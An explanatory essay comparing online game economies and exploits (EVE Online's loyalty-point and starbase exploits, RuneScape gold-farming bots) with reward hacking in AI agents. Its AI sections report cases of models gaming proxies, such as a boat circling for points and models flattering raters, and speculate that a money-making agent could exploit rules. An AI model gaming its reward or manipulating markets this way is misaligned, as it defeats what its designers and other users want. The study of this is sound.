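# What online game economies reveal about AI agents that optimise currency and human ratings

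## How game worlds pay and rate players, and how AI agents are rewarded

A massively multiplayer online game (MMO) is a game in which thousands of players share one lasting world. Each player controls a character who keeps skills and possessions between sessions, so players can get rich. Virtual world is a broader term for any shared online place with its own goods and currency, whether or not it has game goals. Companies have run virtual worlds commercially since the late 1990s. These worlds pay people in currency for some activities, and many also let people rate one another. Players have found ways to collect currency and good ratings without doing what the designers intended, sometimes using bots, which are programs that play an account in place of a person.

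Developers of AI models face a similar problem. They train models on numerical scores, and their customers increasingly give a model a goal, such as making money, and let it act on its own. An AI model that takes many actions in an environment to reach a goal is an AI agent. The two fields have started to overlap. Google DeepMind is using the space game EVE Online to study memory and long-range planning in AI (Scarr, *EVE Online Puts the Hardest Part of “Living Games” to the Test*, 2026), and AI agents already play on RuneScape-style servers with instructions to earn as much money as they can.

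### Faucets, sinks and prices

Game designers call a rule that creates currency or goods a faucet, and one that destroys them a sink. The historian Timothy Burke described both in the three big commercial MMOs of the time in *Rubicite Breastplate Priced to Move, Cheap* (2002). In Asheron's Call and EverQuest, new monsters carrying loot kept replacing the ones that players killed, and computer-run shopkeepers bought the loot for coins. Coins left the world when players bought supplies from those shopkeepers, such as the spell components that magicians in Asheron's Call had to keep buying. Ultima Online sold houses and boats, which removed far larger sums, and its goods decayed until their owners had to replace them, whereas a sword in the other two games lasted forever.

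When one player sells another a shield for 50 coins, the world has as many coins and shields as before, so trade between players is neither a faucet nor a sink.

Suppose that a village has 100 players who hold 10,000 coins between them. Each collects 10 coins a day from monsters, so the faucet creates 1,000 coins a day, and repairs and fees destroy 800. The players also brew 100 potions a day, and each day they spend a tenth of all their coins on them:

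price = (share of coins spent × coins in the village) ÷ potions for sale = (0.1 × 10,000) ÷ 100 = 10 coins

The village gains 200 coins a day. After 50 days it has 20,000 coins and still only 100 potions a day, so a potion costs 20. A newcomer's daily 10 coins used to buy one potion and now buy half of one.

A person collects 10 coins in a two-hour session, and a bot that runs for 20 hours collects 100, so adding ten bots doubles the flow of new coins into the game. The bots' owner is gold farming, which means collecting in-game currency in bulk to sell it. If the buyers spend those coins like any others, prices rise much faster.

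| | Day 0 | Day 10 | Day 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coins in the village, no bots | 10,000 | 12,000 | 20,000 |
| Price of a potion, no bots | 10 | 12 | 20 |
| Coins in the village, ten bots | 10,000 | 22,000 | 70,000 |
| Price of a potion, ten bots | 10 | 22 | 70 |

The example holds many things fixed that change in real games. *The F-Words Of MMOs* (Ludgate, 2011) distinguishes growth in the money supply from a rise in prices, both of which people call inflation, and argues that in most MMOs the money supply can grow without prices rising. One reason is that the game's shops limit prices and take coins out of circulation. If a shop sells unlimited potions at 12 coins, no informed player will pay 13. The other reason is that monsters drop goods as well as coins. Players regard most of these goods as junk and undercut one another to get rid of them. Ludgate expected serious price rises mainly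 in very rare items, which no shop sells.

Recent figures from EVE Online fit this better than they fit the village. The supply of the game's currency, ISK, grew by 7.3% in the last quarter of 2025, according to the blog The Nosy Gamer in *EVE Online's December 2025 Monthly Economic Report* (2026). Yet EVE Online's *Monthly Economic Report* (2026) for February shows mineral prices down about 52% over a year, ships down 21% and ship modules down 13%. According to The Nosy Gamer's *EVE Online's Monthly Economic Report For February 2026* (2026), the most likely explanation is that players were mining more, which made everything built from minerals cheaper. In March the faucets created 17% more ISK than the month before, yet all of EVE Online's price indices kept falling, though minerals rose by 9% in April. Judging what a currency is worth therefore requires looking at the supply of goods as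 well as the amount of money created.

### What a coin is worth outside the game

Real-money trading is the buying or selling of in-game currency or goods for ordinary money against the game's rules. Burke dated the first eBay auction of Ultima Online currency to March 1999. Within two years, players of the three games were trading $5,000 to $12,000 worth of virtual goods on eBay on an average day. One EverQuest seller told Burke they had made over $13,000 in six weeks from a single item that only one monster carried. The work was dull, and the seller kept two computers connected for most of the day and had to be watching when the monster appeared. Burke suspected that many such sellers could have earned more per hour in an ordinary job, but that comparison does not apply to a bot.

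If 100 coins sell for a dollar, each of the owner's ten bots brings in a dollar a day, and another is worth adding as long as it costs less than that to run. The economist John Quiggin argued more generally in *The Everquest economy* (2005) that sellers keep arriving until the exchange rate has fallen far enough to remove the profit. Quiggin also thought that the players as a group lose. Part of the pleasure of owning a fine sword is that others do not have one, so if everybody buys one, they have all spent money without gaining that pleasure.

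Ludgate disagreed about the buyers, arguing that a player who buys gold does no more harm than one who gets a large amount from a friend. On this account, the sellers do the damage through spam, stolen accounts and credit card fraud. Both views seem right, but about different goods. Extra coins have a large effect on the price of scarce goods and little effect on the price of goods that a shop sells without limit.

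Being able to sell game items for real money also makes exploits more valuable. An exploit is a way to gain from a game's rules or code that its designers did not intend. The most destructive kind that Burke described was "duping", or duplicating items. Some players of Asheron's Call learned to crash part of the game's server on purpose, and those who had prepared properly found two copies of certain items when it came back. This spoiled the game when the items had value only inside it, and once there were buyers on eBay, it was also a way to make dollars. Duping harms the operator too. In *Does a virtual economy affect player retention?*, the designer Raph Koster considered it well established that duping makes players leave sooner.

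Some operators now sell tokens that legally link game currency to real money. In EVE Online, players can exchange a token called PLEX for game time or sell it to one another for ISK, the game's currency. In January 2026 they traded about 38.2 million PLEX for 175.1 trillion ISK, according to The Nosy Gamer's *A Different Look At EVE Online's Monthly Economic Report For January 2026* (2026). A month of play usually costs 500 PLEX, or roughly 2.3 billion ISK at January's average price. Illicit trading has continued alongside the legal trade. The Nosy Gamer's *Flying Solo In EVE* (2026) describes an August 2026 case in which the offender was a prominent EVE streamer who had worked with the game's developer.

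### Approval from other players

The second kind of reward comes from people. After a match or a sale, players may be able to rate one another, commend a good teammate or report a bad one. The operator then uses these ratings to assign badges, visibility or penalties.

Reputation mattered in MMOs before anyone scored it. Burke noticed that two characters could have identical statistics and possessions while only one could get other players to help, because only one had earned their respect. Hunting monsters more efficiently did not earn that respect. Approval therefore looks like a good corrective to coins, since it depends on how a player treats others, which games don't measure when they pay out coins.

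The system's weakness is that it counts accounts, and one person can have several. An alt is an extra account or character that the same person controls. Most have innocent uses. Players of Asheron's Call had five characters each and often kept one as a "mule" to store their belongings. But players can also use alts to commend their own main account. Suppose a helpful player earns one commendation every five matches, and so needs 500 matches to earn a hundred. A player with 20 alts, each able to give one commendation a day, could get a hundred in five days without helping anybody.

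Players can use alternate accounts (alts) to raise their own ratings because giving a commendation creates a new one, whereas moving 50 coins from an alt to a main character leaves the owner no richer. The price of a commendation therefore falls towards the price of opening an account, which is a real expense in a game with a monthly fee and close to nothing in a free game. Players can also use alts to file reports against a rival, and a player with a ruined reputation can abandon the account and start again.

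### Rewards for AI models

Reinforcement learning is training that makes an AI model more likely to repeat whatever earned a high score. In supervised learning, a model learns by correcting its errors on a fixed set of examples, whereas in reinforcement learning it acts, changes its environment and receives a numerical score. Interconnects' *Setting ourselves up for exploitation* points out that anything the score leaves out has a weight of zero.

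The number an AI agent is trained to maximise is nearly always a proxy, a measurable substitute for what the designer wants. *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes a program that OpenAI trained to score points in the boat-racing game CoastRunners, which awards them for hitting targets along the course. The boat circled in a lagoon, hitting the same three targets as they reappeared, and scored on average 20% more than human players without finishing the race.

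That is reward hacking, which means scoring well on the proxy while defeating its purpose. It is an example of Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart and usually quoted as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey by Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), describes the same gap between proxy and purpose in the main methods of training current models. In one method, which resembles a commendation system, people compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict which answer they will prefer, and the main model then trains to raise the predicted preference, with a penalty for drifting too far from where it started. The main model may learn to use an authoritative tone and neat formatting because people tended to approve of those. Another method resembles a coin faucet, because a program rewards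 the model whenever the final answer is right or the code passes its tests, however the model got there.

It takes some care to decide when a high score counts as hacking. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) offers a definition that uses a baseline. Let R be what the designer wants, and let J(π, R) be how much of it a way of behaving, π, achieves. Start from a proxy that does go along with R under some ordinary behaviour, π_base. Training on the proxy has produced reward hacking if

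J(π, R) < J(π_base, R),

that is, if the designer ends up with less of what they wanted than ordinary behaviour would have given them. Carried over to the village, the ten bots qualify if the operator wanted an enjoyable game and ordinary players, left alone, would have produced a more enjoyable one. An odd but harmless way of earning coins does not qualify.

When an agent optimises a proxy reward, the true reward typically rises at first and then falls. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022) describes runs in which the two rise together until the true reward collapses while the proxy keeps rising. Good early results are therefore weak evidence that a proxy is safe. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) found the effect across a wide range of environments, but it is not universal. When Pan and colleagues built proxies by hand for nine settings, five led to reward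 hacking and four did not. The research group EleutherAI assembled about 750 coding problems with 26 types of exploit, and its *Investigating reward hacking* reports that getting models to hack through reinforcement learning was harder than expected. Qwen 3 models tended not to carry hacking over from one problem to the next, while GPT-OSS models, in a different kind of training, did so much more readily.

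### Trained, told, or used by a person

An AI model can pursue coins or ratings because its developers rewarded it for them in training, because somebody told it to maximise them, or because a person who wants them uses it as a bot. The behaviour might look the same in all three cases, but evidence from human players applies to each differently.

A model trained to earn coins can usefully be compared with the whole population of players. Burke called the largest group in the three games "utility-maximizers", and described how they tested every new region, dropped characters as soon as somebody found a stronger design, and copied one another until a few routines dominated. When shopkeepers in two remote towns of Asheron's Call paid 120% of the normal price for loot, the towns filled up with sellers. Thousands of players searching for high scores in this way show which rules can be exploited.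 *Measuring Inflation within Virtual Economies using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Stephens and Exton, 2021) proposed using trained agents in place of players so that designers can find exploits and inflation in advance. However, players' behaviour doesn't show how training changes a model. A player who exploits a shopkeeper knows that it is an exploit and remains much the same person outside the game, whereas a model may not know what the designer wanted, and its developers may later give it quite different work.

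Telling a model to get rich does not retrain it. The model responds to the instruction with whatever its earlier training taught it about rules, cheating and what people probably mean. An individual player is the closer analogue for such a model, and individual players varied a lot even though they all faced the same faucets. Most of Burke's maximisers avoided anything that might get them punished, some exploiters accepted the risk of a ban, and a small group of role-players thought that maximising missed the point of a game. The games can therefore show what opportunities an instructed agent would have and which of them paid, but experiments on models are needed to find out how often a model will take a forbidden one. The record is also biased, because exploiters keep quiet and the known cases are mostly the ones that somebody noticed.

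Game economies provide the most direct evidence about people who use bots. Players of Ultima Online were already writing macros that repeated one trade skill until the character mastered it, and gold farmers calculated their profits in dollars. Replacing the macro with an AI agent doesn't change the owner's motive, but it may change how much one person can farm and how hard it is for the game's operator to tell the bot from a player.

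## EVE Online, 2012: a reward calculated from prices that players could set

In May 2012 CCP, the developer of EVE Online, added a faucet that paid according to market prices instead of a fixed amount. Players set those prices by trading with one another, and five of them soon found that they could earn the reward by blowing up their own cargo ships.

The faucet belonged to factional warfare, in which players join the militia of one of four computer-run factions and fight over territory. Members earn loyalty points (LP) and spend them in their faction's shop, along with some ISK, the game's main currency. They can sell what they buy to other players, so LP have a rough price in ISK. CCP was unhappy that missions against computer-controlled enemies paid the most, and wanted to reward people who risked their ships against other players. CCP's *Factional Warfare overhaul*, a post from shortly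 before the change, gave the formula for a kill:

LP = (market value of ship − maximum insurance payout + value of fitted equipment + value of cargo) ÷ 10,000

CCP wanted to reward risky fighting and used the market value destroyed as a proxy for it. One of its examples was a freighter worth 1,115 million ISK, insurable for 839 million and carrying 1,000 million of cargo. Destroying it would earn 127,600 LP, compared with 2,000 under the old system.

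CCP had tried to prevent farming with two rules. The formula subtracted the maximum insurance payout even if the owner had never bought insurance, and players got no LP for defending a site they already held, because otherwise they could have farmed one in safe territory. These rules addressed players who staged fights, but not players who changed the prices the formula used.

### Blowing up datacores

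The scheme is unusually well documented because a player and the developer published accounts of it within a week of each other. Aryth, who led the economic group of a large player alliance called Goonswarm, described it in *Goons 4x4ing through the Sandbox* (2012), and the developer, CCP, did so in *The FW Exploit 2012* (2012). The two accounts agree about the mechanism. Aryth was boasting, so the claimed riches may be exaggerated, but the post also gives the prices of one item, which are enough to check whether the scheme could work.

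That item was the hydromagnetic datacore, a research component that CCP had just added to the faction shops. The shops charged less when a faction was winning the war. When the Minmatar faction was at the fourth of five levels, everything was half price and a datacore cost 25 LP plus 25,000 ISK. The game's estimate of its market value was 317,000 ISK.

The players enlisted characters in two opposing militias. One character loaded datacores into a hauler, and an alt on the other side destroyed it and collected the LP. By the formula, each datacore should have earned 317,000 ÷ 10,000 = 31.7 LP.

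At first it earned twice that. Some cargo survives when a ship explodes, and a bug in the new release paid LP for the surviving cargo as well as the destroyed cargo. The players picked up the survivors, loaded them into another ship and blew them up again until nothing was left. If about half survives each time, the total for one datacore is

31.7 × (1 + ½ + ¼ + …) = 63.4 LP

which fits the 63.5 that Aryth reported. The players then spent 25 of those LP on the next datacore and had 38.5 left over. They could turn LP into ISK at about 2,000 ISK each by buying implants from the shop and selling them, so the surplus was worth 77,000 ISK, against the 25,000 ISK that the shop had charged. A load of 100,000 datacores would have made 5.2 billion ISK, if LP had kept their price.

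CCP noticed the bug and stopped awarding LP for cargo that survived. Players could now earn LP from a datacore only once, when it was destroyed. They received 31.7 LP for it and had 6.7 LP left after replacing it. Those 6.7 LP were worth 13,400 ISK, less than the 25,000 ISK they had also paid.

| Per datacore | With the cargo bug | After the fix | After the fix, at ten times the price |
|---|---|---|---|
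| Market value in the formula (ISK) | 317,000 | 317,000 | 3,170,000 |
| LP earned | 63.5 | 31.7 | 317 |
| LP left after buying another | 38.5 | 6.7 | 292 |
| Value of those LP at 2,000 ISK each | 77,000 | 13,400 | 584,000 |
| ISK paid to the shop | 25,000 | 25,000 | 25,000 |
| Profit or loss (ISK) | +52,000 | −11,600 | +559,000 |
| ISK paid per LP gained | 649 | 3,731 | 86 |

The last column is hypothetical, but it shows that the players needed an item with a shop price like the datacore's and a much higher market value in the game's records. The rest of the loop could stay the same.

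### Trading with themselves

To raise the recorded value, the players had to know how the game calculated it. They guessed that it was an average over the whole game for the previous three months. CCP later described it as a rolling average of what players had paid for the item. The players tested their guess by repeatedly selling themselves an almost worthless implant at inflated prices. Players bought perhaps five to ten of these implants in 90 days. They then waited and checked the estimated value that the game shows for items in a player's cargo hold, which had gone up.

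It is easy to see why they chose something that hardly anybody bought. Suppose that ten units of an item have sold in three months at 100,000 ISK each, and the players now sell themselves ten more at 10 million. The average becomes

(10 × 100,000 + 10 × 10,000,000) ÷ 20 = 5,050,000 ISK

If 10,000 units had sold at the ordinary price, the same ten purchases would have raised the average only to about 110,000. Either way, the inflated purchases cost the group very little, because it pays its own characters and loses only the market taxes.

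The players then picked an unused item from the faction shop, bought it from themselves at inflated prices in a remote part of the game, and waited for the records to update. Aryth wrote that LP then cost them 81 ISK each. The post doesn't name the item, so nobody can recompute that figure exactly, but it is believable. An item with the datacore's shop price would produce LP at 81 ISK each if its recorded value were about 3.3 million ISK, roughly ten times the datacore's.

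The group also had some control over the shop's prices. Players could donate LP to the star systems their side held, and enough donations raised the whole faction's level and cut its prices. Whenever Minmatar fell below level four, the group donated enough LP to restore it. According to Aryth, the ordinary members of the militia thought they were winning through their own skill.

The group had spotted the weakness when CCP published the formula, and had worked through it in a spreadsheet before the release. The boat in OpenAI's racing game had to find the lagoon by chance during training before it could learn to circle there. An AI agent told to make money and given the documentation could find a weakness by reading the rules, as the players did.

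### Why dividing by 10,000 didn't help

Aryth reconstructed the designers' reasoning. If an LP is worth 1,000 ISK, then awarding one LP for every 10,000 ISK destroyed returns a tenth of the value. Players who blow up their own goods lose the other nine tenths, so they have no reason to do it. LP actually sold for 2,000 ISK, which raised the return to a fifth, but the formula still looks safe because players would lose the other four fifths.

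But that reasoning requires the recorded value to be close to what the goods cost the person destroying them. The divisor set a threshold, so self-destruction was profitable once an item cost less than a fifth of its recorded value. Counting LP at 2,000 ISK, a datacore cost 75,000 ISK from the half-price shop, or 24% of its recorded value of 317,000 ISK. Nobody needed to manipulate its price to bring it that close to the threshold. The cargo bug then raised the threshold to two fifths, which put the datacore well below it.

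Once players could set the recorded value, the threshold hardly mattered. If CCP had divided by 100,000, players would have needed a recorded value ten times higher. For an item with almost no other buyers, they could mostly get that by entering a higher price in the sell order. The same problem would arise for an AI agent scored on the market value of its holdings if it could trade any of them in a thin market. Scaling the score down would not help, because that usually leaves the agent's best strategy unchanged.

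Capping the reward works better. On the EVE Online forums, in *New dev blog* (2012), a player called Vincent Athena suggested that destroying an item from a faction shop should never earn more loyalty points (LP) than the shop charges for it. A datacore would then return at most 25 LP, and each cycle would lose 25,000 ISK. The same player noted that people could still inflate the price of an unpopular item that no faction shop sells but that they can manufacture cheaply. Two players in different alliances could also cooperate in secret, with one raising the price and the other pretending to have discovered a bargain.

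### Was it cheating?

On June 21, 2012, CCP announced in *A message from Team Security on average item pricing* (CCP Guard, 2012) that it had adjusted some average prices by hand and would reverse any proceeds of manipulation. This response was not obvious in advance. Before the announcement, Hafer had noted in PC Gamer that CCP had a history of siding with inventive players unless they were using an obvious bug.

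Manipulating a market was legal in EVE and remained so. In the forum thread, CCP's head of security, who went by CCP Sreegs, repeated that nobody had called moving prices an exploit. The exploit was buying something and deliberately destroying it to create value in another currency. Sreegs compared it to buying a lamp, smashing it, and having the manufacturer send you more than you had paid, over and over.

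Aryth and others in the alliance asked whether it is an exploit to use a gap between recorded value and real cost if the gap arose on its own. EVE players had once built ships on a large scale to destroy them for the insurance money, and one player pointed out in the thread that this had been legal. Sreegs declined to discuss hypotheticals, but said that CCP would probably be displeased by anyone printing money from nowhere or in tremendous volume. That standard depends on the result, so a player or an AI agent can't easily check in advance what is allowed.

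Another player objected, correctly, that nobody had printed money. The faction shop charges ISK for everything, so each trip round the loop destroyed some. The profit came from other players, who bought the implants and datacores while the value of their own stock and LP fell. Because the exploit created LP and destroyed ISK, a chart of the ISK supply would not have revealed the problem. The exploit did show up in CCP's chart of LP earned, as an enormous spike lasting about two weeks.

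### Reporting an exploit after using it

CCP found that five players had taken part and that they had exploited the problem for about two weeks before reporting it themselves. It seized their LP and the items they had bought with LP, and said it would remove their gains and return the ISK they had put in. Their accounts stayed in good standing because they had come forward.

The person who made the report also received a reward under PLEX for Snitches, a scheme named after EVE's game-time token. *Responsible Disclosure* (CCP Sreegs, 2011) had proposed the scheme nine months earlier. Players who found security problems had been sending them through the ordinary support system, where the staff might not understand them, or posting them on public forums, where anyone could copy them. The post gave players an email address that went straight to the security team, and promised rewards for reports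 detailed enough for CCP to reproduce the problem. It also explained that people should report a problem before experimenting further because computers "aren't very good at logging intent", so someone testing a flaw looks the same in the logs as someone profiting from it.

By that standard the five had reported far too late, and CCP told them they should have done it "before actually using the system". But the settlement left them no worse off than when they started. A player who expected the same treatment would have little reason to report a flaw before using it, since they would keep the profit if CCP never found out and get their money back if it did. A ban would have removed the incentive to use the flaw first, but it would also have given the next group a reason to keep quiet. One decision can't show which effect is bigger.

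Jagex, the developer of RuneScape, has a stricter rule. In its *Rules of RuneScape*, it promises not to ban anyone who discovers a bug, reports it and does not use it again, but warns that players who keep exploiting one do get banned. Two weeks of profitable use would be grounds for a ban under those rules.

CCP's scheme worked as intended at least once. In June 2013, *EVElopedia downtime extended* (CCP Stillman, 2013) described how a player's report of a possible information leak led the company to take down a new version of its online encyclopedia that had been up for only a few hours. The player got what Stillman called a handsome reward. But that player had no obvious way to make billions of ISK from the leak, so the case is weak evidence about whether a token can compete with a very lucrative exploit.

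### The exploit comes back

CCP changed the code in 2012 to keep average prices closer to real costs. Two weeks after the Havoc release, CCP's *Exploit Notification* (2023) reported that groups of players were again manipulating the market and destroying their own characters, in some cases hundreds of times, to farm a pirate faction's loyalty points. CCP warned the worst offenders and confiscated their loyalty points and blueprints.

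The likely reason is that somebody had removed the fix, as The Nosy Gamer's *High BPO Research Costs And An Old FW Loyalty Point Exploit* (2025) concludes. It cites a 2025 interview in which a CCP developer blamed the old exploit for item values that the game still calculated wrongly, which had made some blueprints very expensive to research. The code that protected the LP faucet seems to have interfered with other features that used the same estimates, which would help explain its removal. It isn't clear whether CCP ever restored the fix. CCP's *Known & Declared Exploits*, its current list of exploits, includes this one, so part of the protection is now a rule and a threat of punishment.

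### The starbase bug

Apart from the cargo bug, the software in the 2012 case worked as designed. EVE's other famous exploit was a plain programming error, which CCP's *War makes thieves and peace hangs them* (2009) describes in detail.

Players could build starbases with reactors, which turned raw materials into more valuable ones every hour. A control tower checked each structure in turn, following the links between them. To save computing time, the programmers had it skip any reactor with nothing linked to it, since a reactor without inputs couldn't run. But if the owner cut the links to a reactor that was already running, the tower skipped it, and the reactor's status still showed that it had produced something in the previous hour. The storage silo at the other end therefore kept adding an hour's output every hour, while the reactor consumed nothing.

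The bug had probably existed since CCP introduced starbases. Players reported it twice in October 2005 and once in October 2007, and each time staff treated it as one customer's technical problem. CCP's December 2008 *Update regarding the Starbase exploit* still said that the company could not confirm any report from 2004 to 2006. The people using the bug kept it secret and worked on a small scale until 2007, when new ways of making advanced equipment raised the price of the materials. When CCP caught the bug in December 2008, seven player corporations were running 232 bugged reactors at 178 starbases. CCP estimated their total gains at between 6 and 12 trillion ISK.

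The exploit was hard to see in an economy with more than 964 trillion ISK of trade in 2008. The total supply of the materials had been growing for years along with demand, so it looked normal. CCP saw the pattern only when it separated out the ten biggest exploiters, whose sales had jumped in June 2008 as prices fell. It promised to start checking automatically for anomalies in individual items.

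CCP destroyed all 178 starbases and banned 134 accounts. Two of the corporations, including the largest, had been selling the proceeds for real money. CCP treated these players much more harshly than the five in 2012, for reasons that are fairly clear. Its policy already prescribed permanent bans for creating goods from nothing, nobody could credibly mistake a reactor without inputs for clever trading, and the exploiters hadn't come forward. The repair was also clearer. CCP made the tower check every reactor, and nobody needed the old behaviour for anything else. Fixing a bad reward formula was harder because the estimates it relied on had other uses.

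### A hat and a meme coin

The five players' gains in 2012 were LP, goods and ISK in CCP's own database, so CCP could find them and take them back. It couldn't do that with the real money that two of the starbase corporations had made from their sales. In a case from September 2026, the payoff was meant to come from outside the game. GamesRadar+'s *Crypto traders rigged the market of classic MMO Old School RuneScape* (2026) reports that cryptocurrency traders had tied a meme coin, a cryptocurrency that depends mostly on publicity, to Robin Hood hats, a fairly rare item that RuneScape players get from a kind of scavenger hunt. The traders then began hoarding the hats. They seem to have hoped that a visible shortage in a popular game would give them a story to promote the coin with, attract buyers and generate trading fees.

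The scheme could be profitable even if the hats lost money. If hoarding them loses the equivalent of $1,000 but brings in $5,000 in fees on the coin, the scheme makes $4,000, though someone watching only the game's market would see bad trades. Jagex had no reward formula to repair, because the link between the hat and the coin existed entirely outside its game.

Jagex responded with a rule about conduct. Its policy, as quoted by GamesRadar+, takes a "zero-tolerance approach" to cryptocurrency and market manipulation. It classes such schemes as real-world trading, Jagex's term for real-money trading, because people are acting for real financial gain. Jagex alone decides what counts as malicious manipulation, and it may also act against players whose trades have unintended effects on the economy, in proportion to their suspected intent. This is broader than CCP's position in 2012, when players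 could manipulate prices freely and got into trouble only for profiting through the LP formula. Jagex's rule also depends on judging intent, which CCP Sreegs had warned that logs record poorly. An AI agent buying hats for its owner would leave much the same purchase record as a collector who likes hats. The evidence that distinguishes them would be in the owner's instructions or cryptocurrency wallet, which Jagex can't see.

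## RuneScape: bots that farm gold and the attempts to remove them

Most cheating in RuneScape is ordinary gold farming with bots. Jagex has been removing these bots for well over a decade, sometimes by the million, and has published figures along the way. The figures cover both RuneScape and Old School RuneScape, which opened in 2013 and recreates a much earlier version of the game. Old School RuneScape now accounts for nearly all the bans.

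### What the bots collect

A bot's owner wants work that is repetitive, safe and open to a new character. Jagex's *Protecting Game Integrity* (2017) lists popular choices, including trapping small animals called chinchompas, killing dragons, and buying cheap runes from a computer-run shop. Bots also bought battlestaves from another shop because any player could buy them. Some bots take on harder tasks. Jagex's *Bots, Bans and Appeals* reports that in early 2024 the company was banning about 67,000 Old School accounts a week, 2,800 of which had been fighting popular bosses.

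A bot's owner can sell the goods directly for real money, or sell them to other players for gold and then sell the gold, according to Energiaa's *Botting industry in online multiplayer games*. In 2011 the great majority of gold farming used disposable free accounts, which made gold and passed it on for sale, according to Jagex's *Anti-Gold-Farming Measures*. Losing one of these accounts did little harm to its owner, especially if the gold had already been passed on.

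A bot that traps chinchompas adds only goods to the economy, unlike the coin-collecting bots in the village example, so the goods get cheaper. Old School RuneScape Wiki's *Botting* gives the example of chaos druids, monsters that are fairly safe to kill and often drop good herbs. Bots killed them in large numbers, and the price of those herbs fell. Suppose an honest player collects 200 herbs an hour. The player earns 100,000 coins an hour when herbs sell for 500 coins each, but only 50,000 if bots push the price down to 250. Players who buy herbs gain, and some players defend bots for doing work that nobody wants to do.

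Rare items become more expensive, though, because bot owners have plenty of gold and outbid honest players for them. When Jagex bans an owner, the items stay locked in the account, which also pushes prices up. An honest gatherer therefore earns less and has to save longer for rare items.

Bots also crowd out human players. GamesRadar+'s *After report on MMO's bot problem* describes a case from September 2025 in Last Man Standing, a minigame in which players fight one another. Players discovered that if they typed "how many" in the chat, so many other characters replied at once with a string of numbers that the answers ran off the screen. A Jagex moderator tried it and then banned the bots.

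### The mass ban of October 2011

At the start of 2011 Jagex brought back unrestricted trade between players, knowing that this would attract bots. By October its chief operating officer, Daniel Clough, had admitted in *Update on our ongoing battle against bots* that the war against bots was "not going in our favour". Jagex faced companies that worked around the clock on nothing but bots.

A week later, in *Bot-Busting and Bonuses For All*, Jagex announced an update that would permanently disable "reflection" bots, which read the game's data directly instead of the picture on the screen. Jagex believed this would deal with 98% of the game's bots.

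The update went live on October 25. PC Gamer's *Runescape bot nuking event bans 1.5 million bots in one day* repeated Jagex's figures of 1.5 million bans on the day and 7.7 million since that Tuesday. Guinness World Records' *Most bots banned in a week* lists the larger figure as a record. Some of the numbers look doubtful. Jagex had already reported 1.5 million recent bans before the update, so the one-day total may be an older figure. It also estimated that it had disabled 98% of bots, exactly the share it had predicted.

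The figure of 7.7 million is at least plausible. People were creating 100,000 to 200,000 bot accounts a day, and Jagex's chief executive Mark Gerhard, writing as Mod MMG in *Mod MMG on Myths and Misconceptions*, recalled that each one used to last several weeks. At 200,000 a day, creating 7.7 million accounts would take about 38 days.

Two other figures are more useful because they describe what was left after the bans. Player activity fell by 60%, and the number of new accounts from China and Korea fell from 173,000 a week to 953. Bots had made up a much smaller share of players than of activity, because farmers typically run a bot for 24 hours a day, whereas the average player was on for about two. Mod MMG calculated that one bot therefore added as much to the number of players online as 12 people did. At those rates, 2.5 bots would play 60 hours a day and 20 people would play 40, so bots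 could account for 60% of activity while making up only one in nine active characters. A company that judged its success by the number of players online would have considered the mass ban a serious failure.

Mod MMG wrote that 95% of the bots disappeared overnight, but that bot developers adapted and were back to their old volumes within a year. Jagex had by then started banning new accounts faster, so the same volume of accounts may have meant fewer bots in the game at any one time.

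Jagex later tried to recognise bots instead of breaking their software. By 2013, according to Mod MMG, it could detect all bots within hours, and it then waited a random few days before banning them so that their owners could not work out what had led to the ban. The claim that it could detect all bots is hard to believe given what came later. A similar delay in training an AI agent would make it harder for the agent to learn how to avoid detection, but also harder for it to learn which of its actions had broken the rules.

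### Suing the bot makers

In *Fighting the bots*, Clough announced that Jagex was also pursuing several bot developers and trying to obtain the details of everyone who had bought a bot.

One US case, against the makers of a program called iBOT, took two years. Mark and Eric Snellman, who traded as Impulse Software, lost on every count. According to their farewell statement, which Jagex published, they had to pay an undisclosed sum and hand over their websites, code and customer details, along with the names of people who had sold scripts for iBOT. If they ever developed botting software again, they would owe Jagex at least $1 million. They also said they had not managed to repair iBOT since the mass ban. They were not neutral witnesses, since they had just lost to Jagex and were apologising to it, but their account fits the fall in activity. Patent Arcade's *Jagex Wins Court Case Against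 Bot Developers* quotes Clough as saying that the game's economy had settled down in the months after the ban.

In 2020 another court case shut down RSBot and the Powerbot website, which Mein-MMO's *MMORPG RuneScape fights hard against bots* (2020) describes as the two largest bots in RuneScape. Honest players were pleased, but some pointed out that the reason for using bots remained. One wanted Jagex to make the game less of a grind.

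They had a point, because the bots recovered within a year of the mass ban even though the Snellmans had left the business, and Jagex banned 6.9 million accounts in 2023, three years after Powerbot closed. A lawsuit removes one supplier, may scare others, and can produce a useful list of customers. It changes the price of gold only if the remaining suppliers can't meet the demand.

### What a count of bans measures

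Jagex tends to answer complaints about bots by saying how many it has banned. In February 2024 the investment firm CVC bought the company, and a source close to CVC told the Financial Times that bots were part of the RuneScape ecosystem and that the goal was a sort of equilibrium between players and bots. PC Gamer's *Old School RuneScape players revolt after new big money owners say bots are fine* reports that players were furious and that Jagex's staff replied with ban totals.

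Players had some reason to wonder about Jagex's motives, since some gold farmers paid it for membership. A tenth of the accounts that Jagex banned in 2011 belonged to paying members, and its *The War against Bots Continues* reports that it banned 20,000 paying gold farmers in one night. In a post preserved on devtrackers.gg, Jagex's staff insisted that paying for several accounts never affects a decision to ban. The 20,000 bans support this claim, since Jagex gave up those subscriptions.

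But ban totals can't show how many bots are left. If owners create bots at a steady rate, then

active bots = new bots per day × average days before a ban

and once things have settled down, Jagex bans as many bots per day as the owners create, however long each one lasts.

| Hypothetical case | New bots per day | Days before a ban | Active bots | Bans per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow bans | 10,000 | 30 | 300,000 | 10,000 |
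| Faster bans | 10,000 | 3 | 30,000 | 10,000 |
| Faster bans, and owners replace their losses | 30,000 | 3 | 90,000 | 30,000 |

The second row has a tenth as many bots as the first but the same number of bans. The third row has three times as many bans as the first, and still far fewer bots. Bans could equally triple because three times as many people had started botting.

The ban totals are hard to compare. Jagex banned 237,923 bots in Old School RuneScape in October 2017. PC Gamer attributed the 6.9 million bans of 2023 to Old School RuneScape, but Jagex did not name a game in its post. For 2025, Jagex's *Player Support* (2025) lists 4.29 million bans in Old School RuneScape and 135,000 in RuneScape. Notebookcheck's *Old School RuneScape finally feels fair again as Jagex bans 6.2 Million* (2026) reported 6.2 million bans in 2026 by the start of June.

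| Period | Bans | Average per month |
|---|---|---|
| October 2017, Old School only | 237,923 | 0.24 million |
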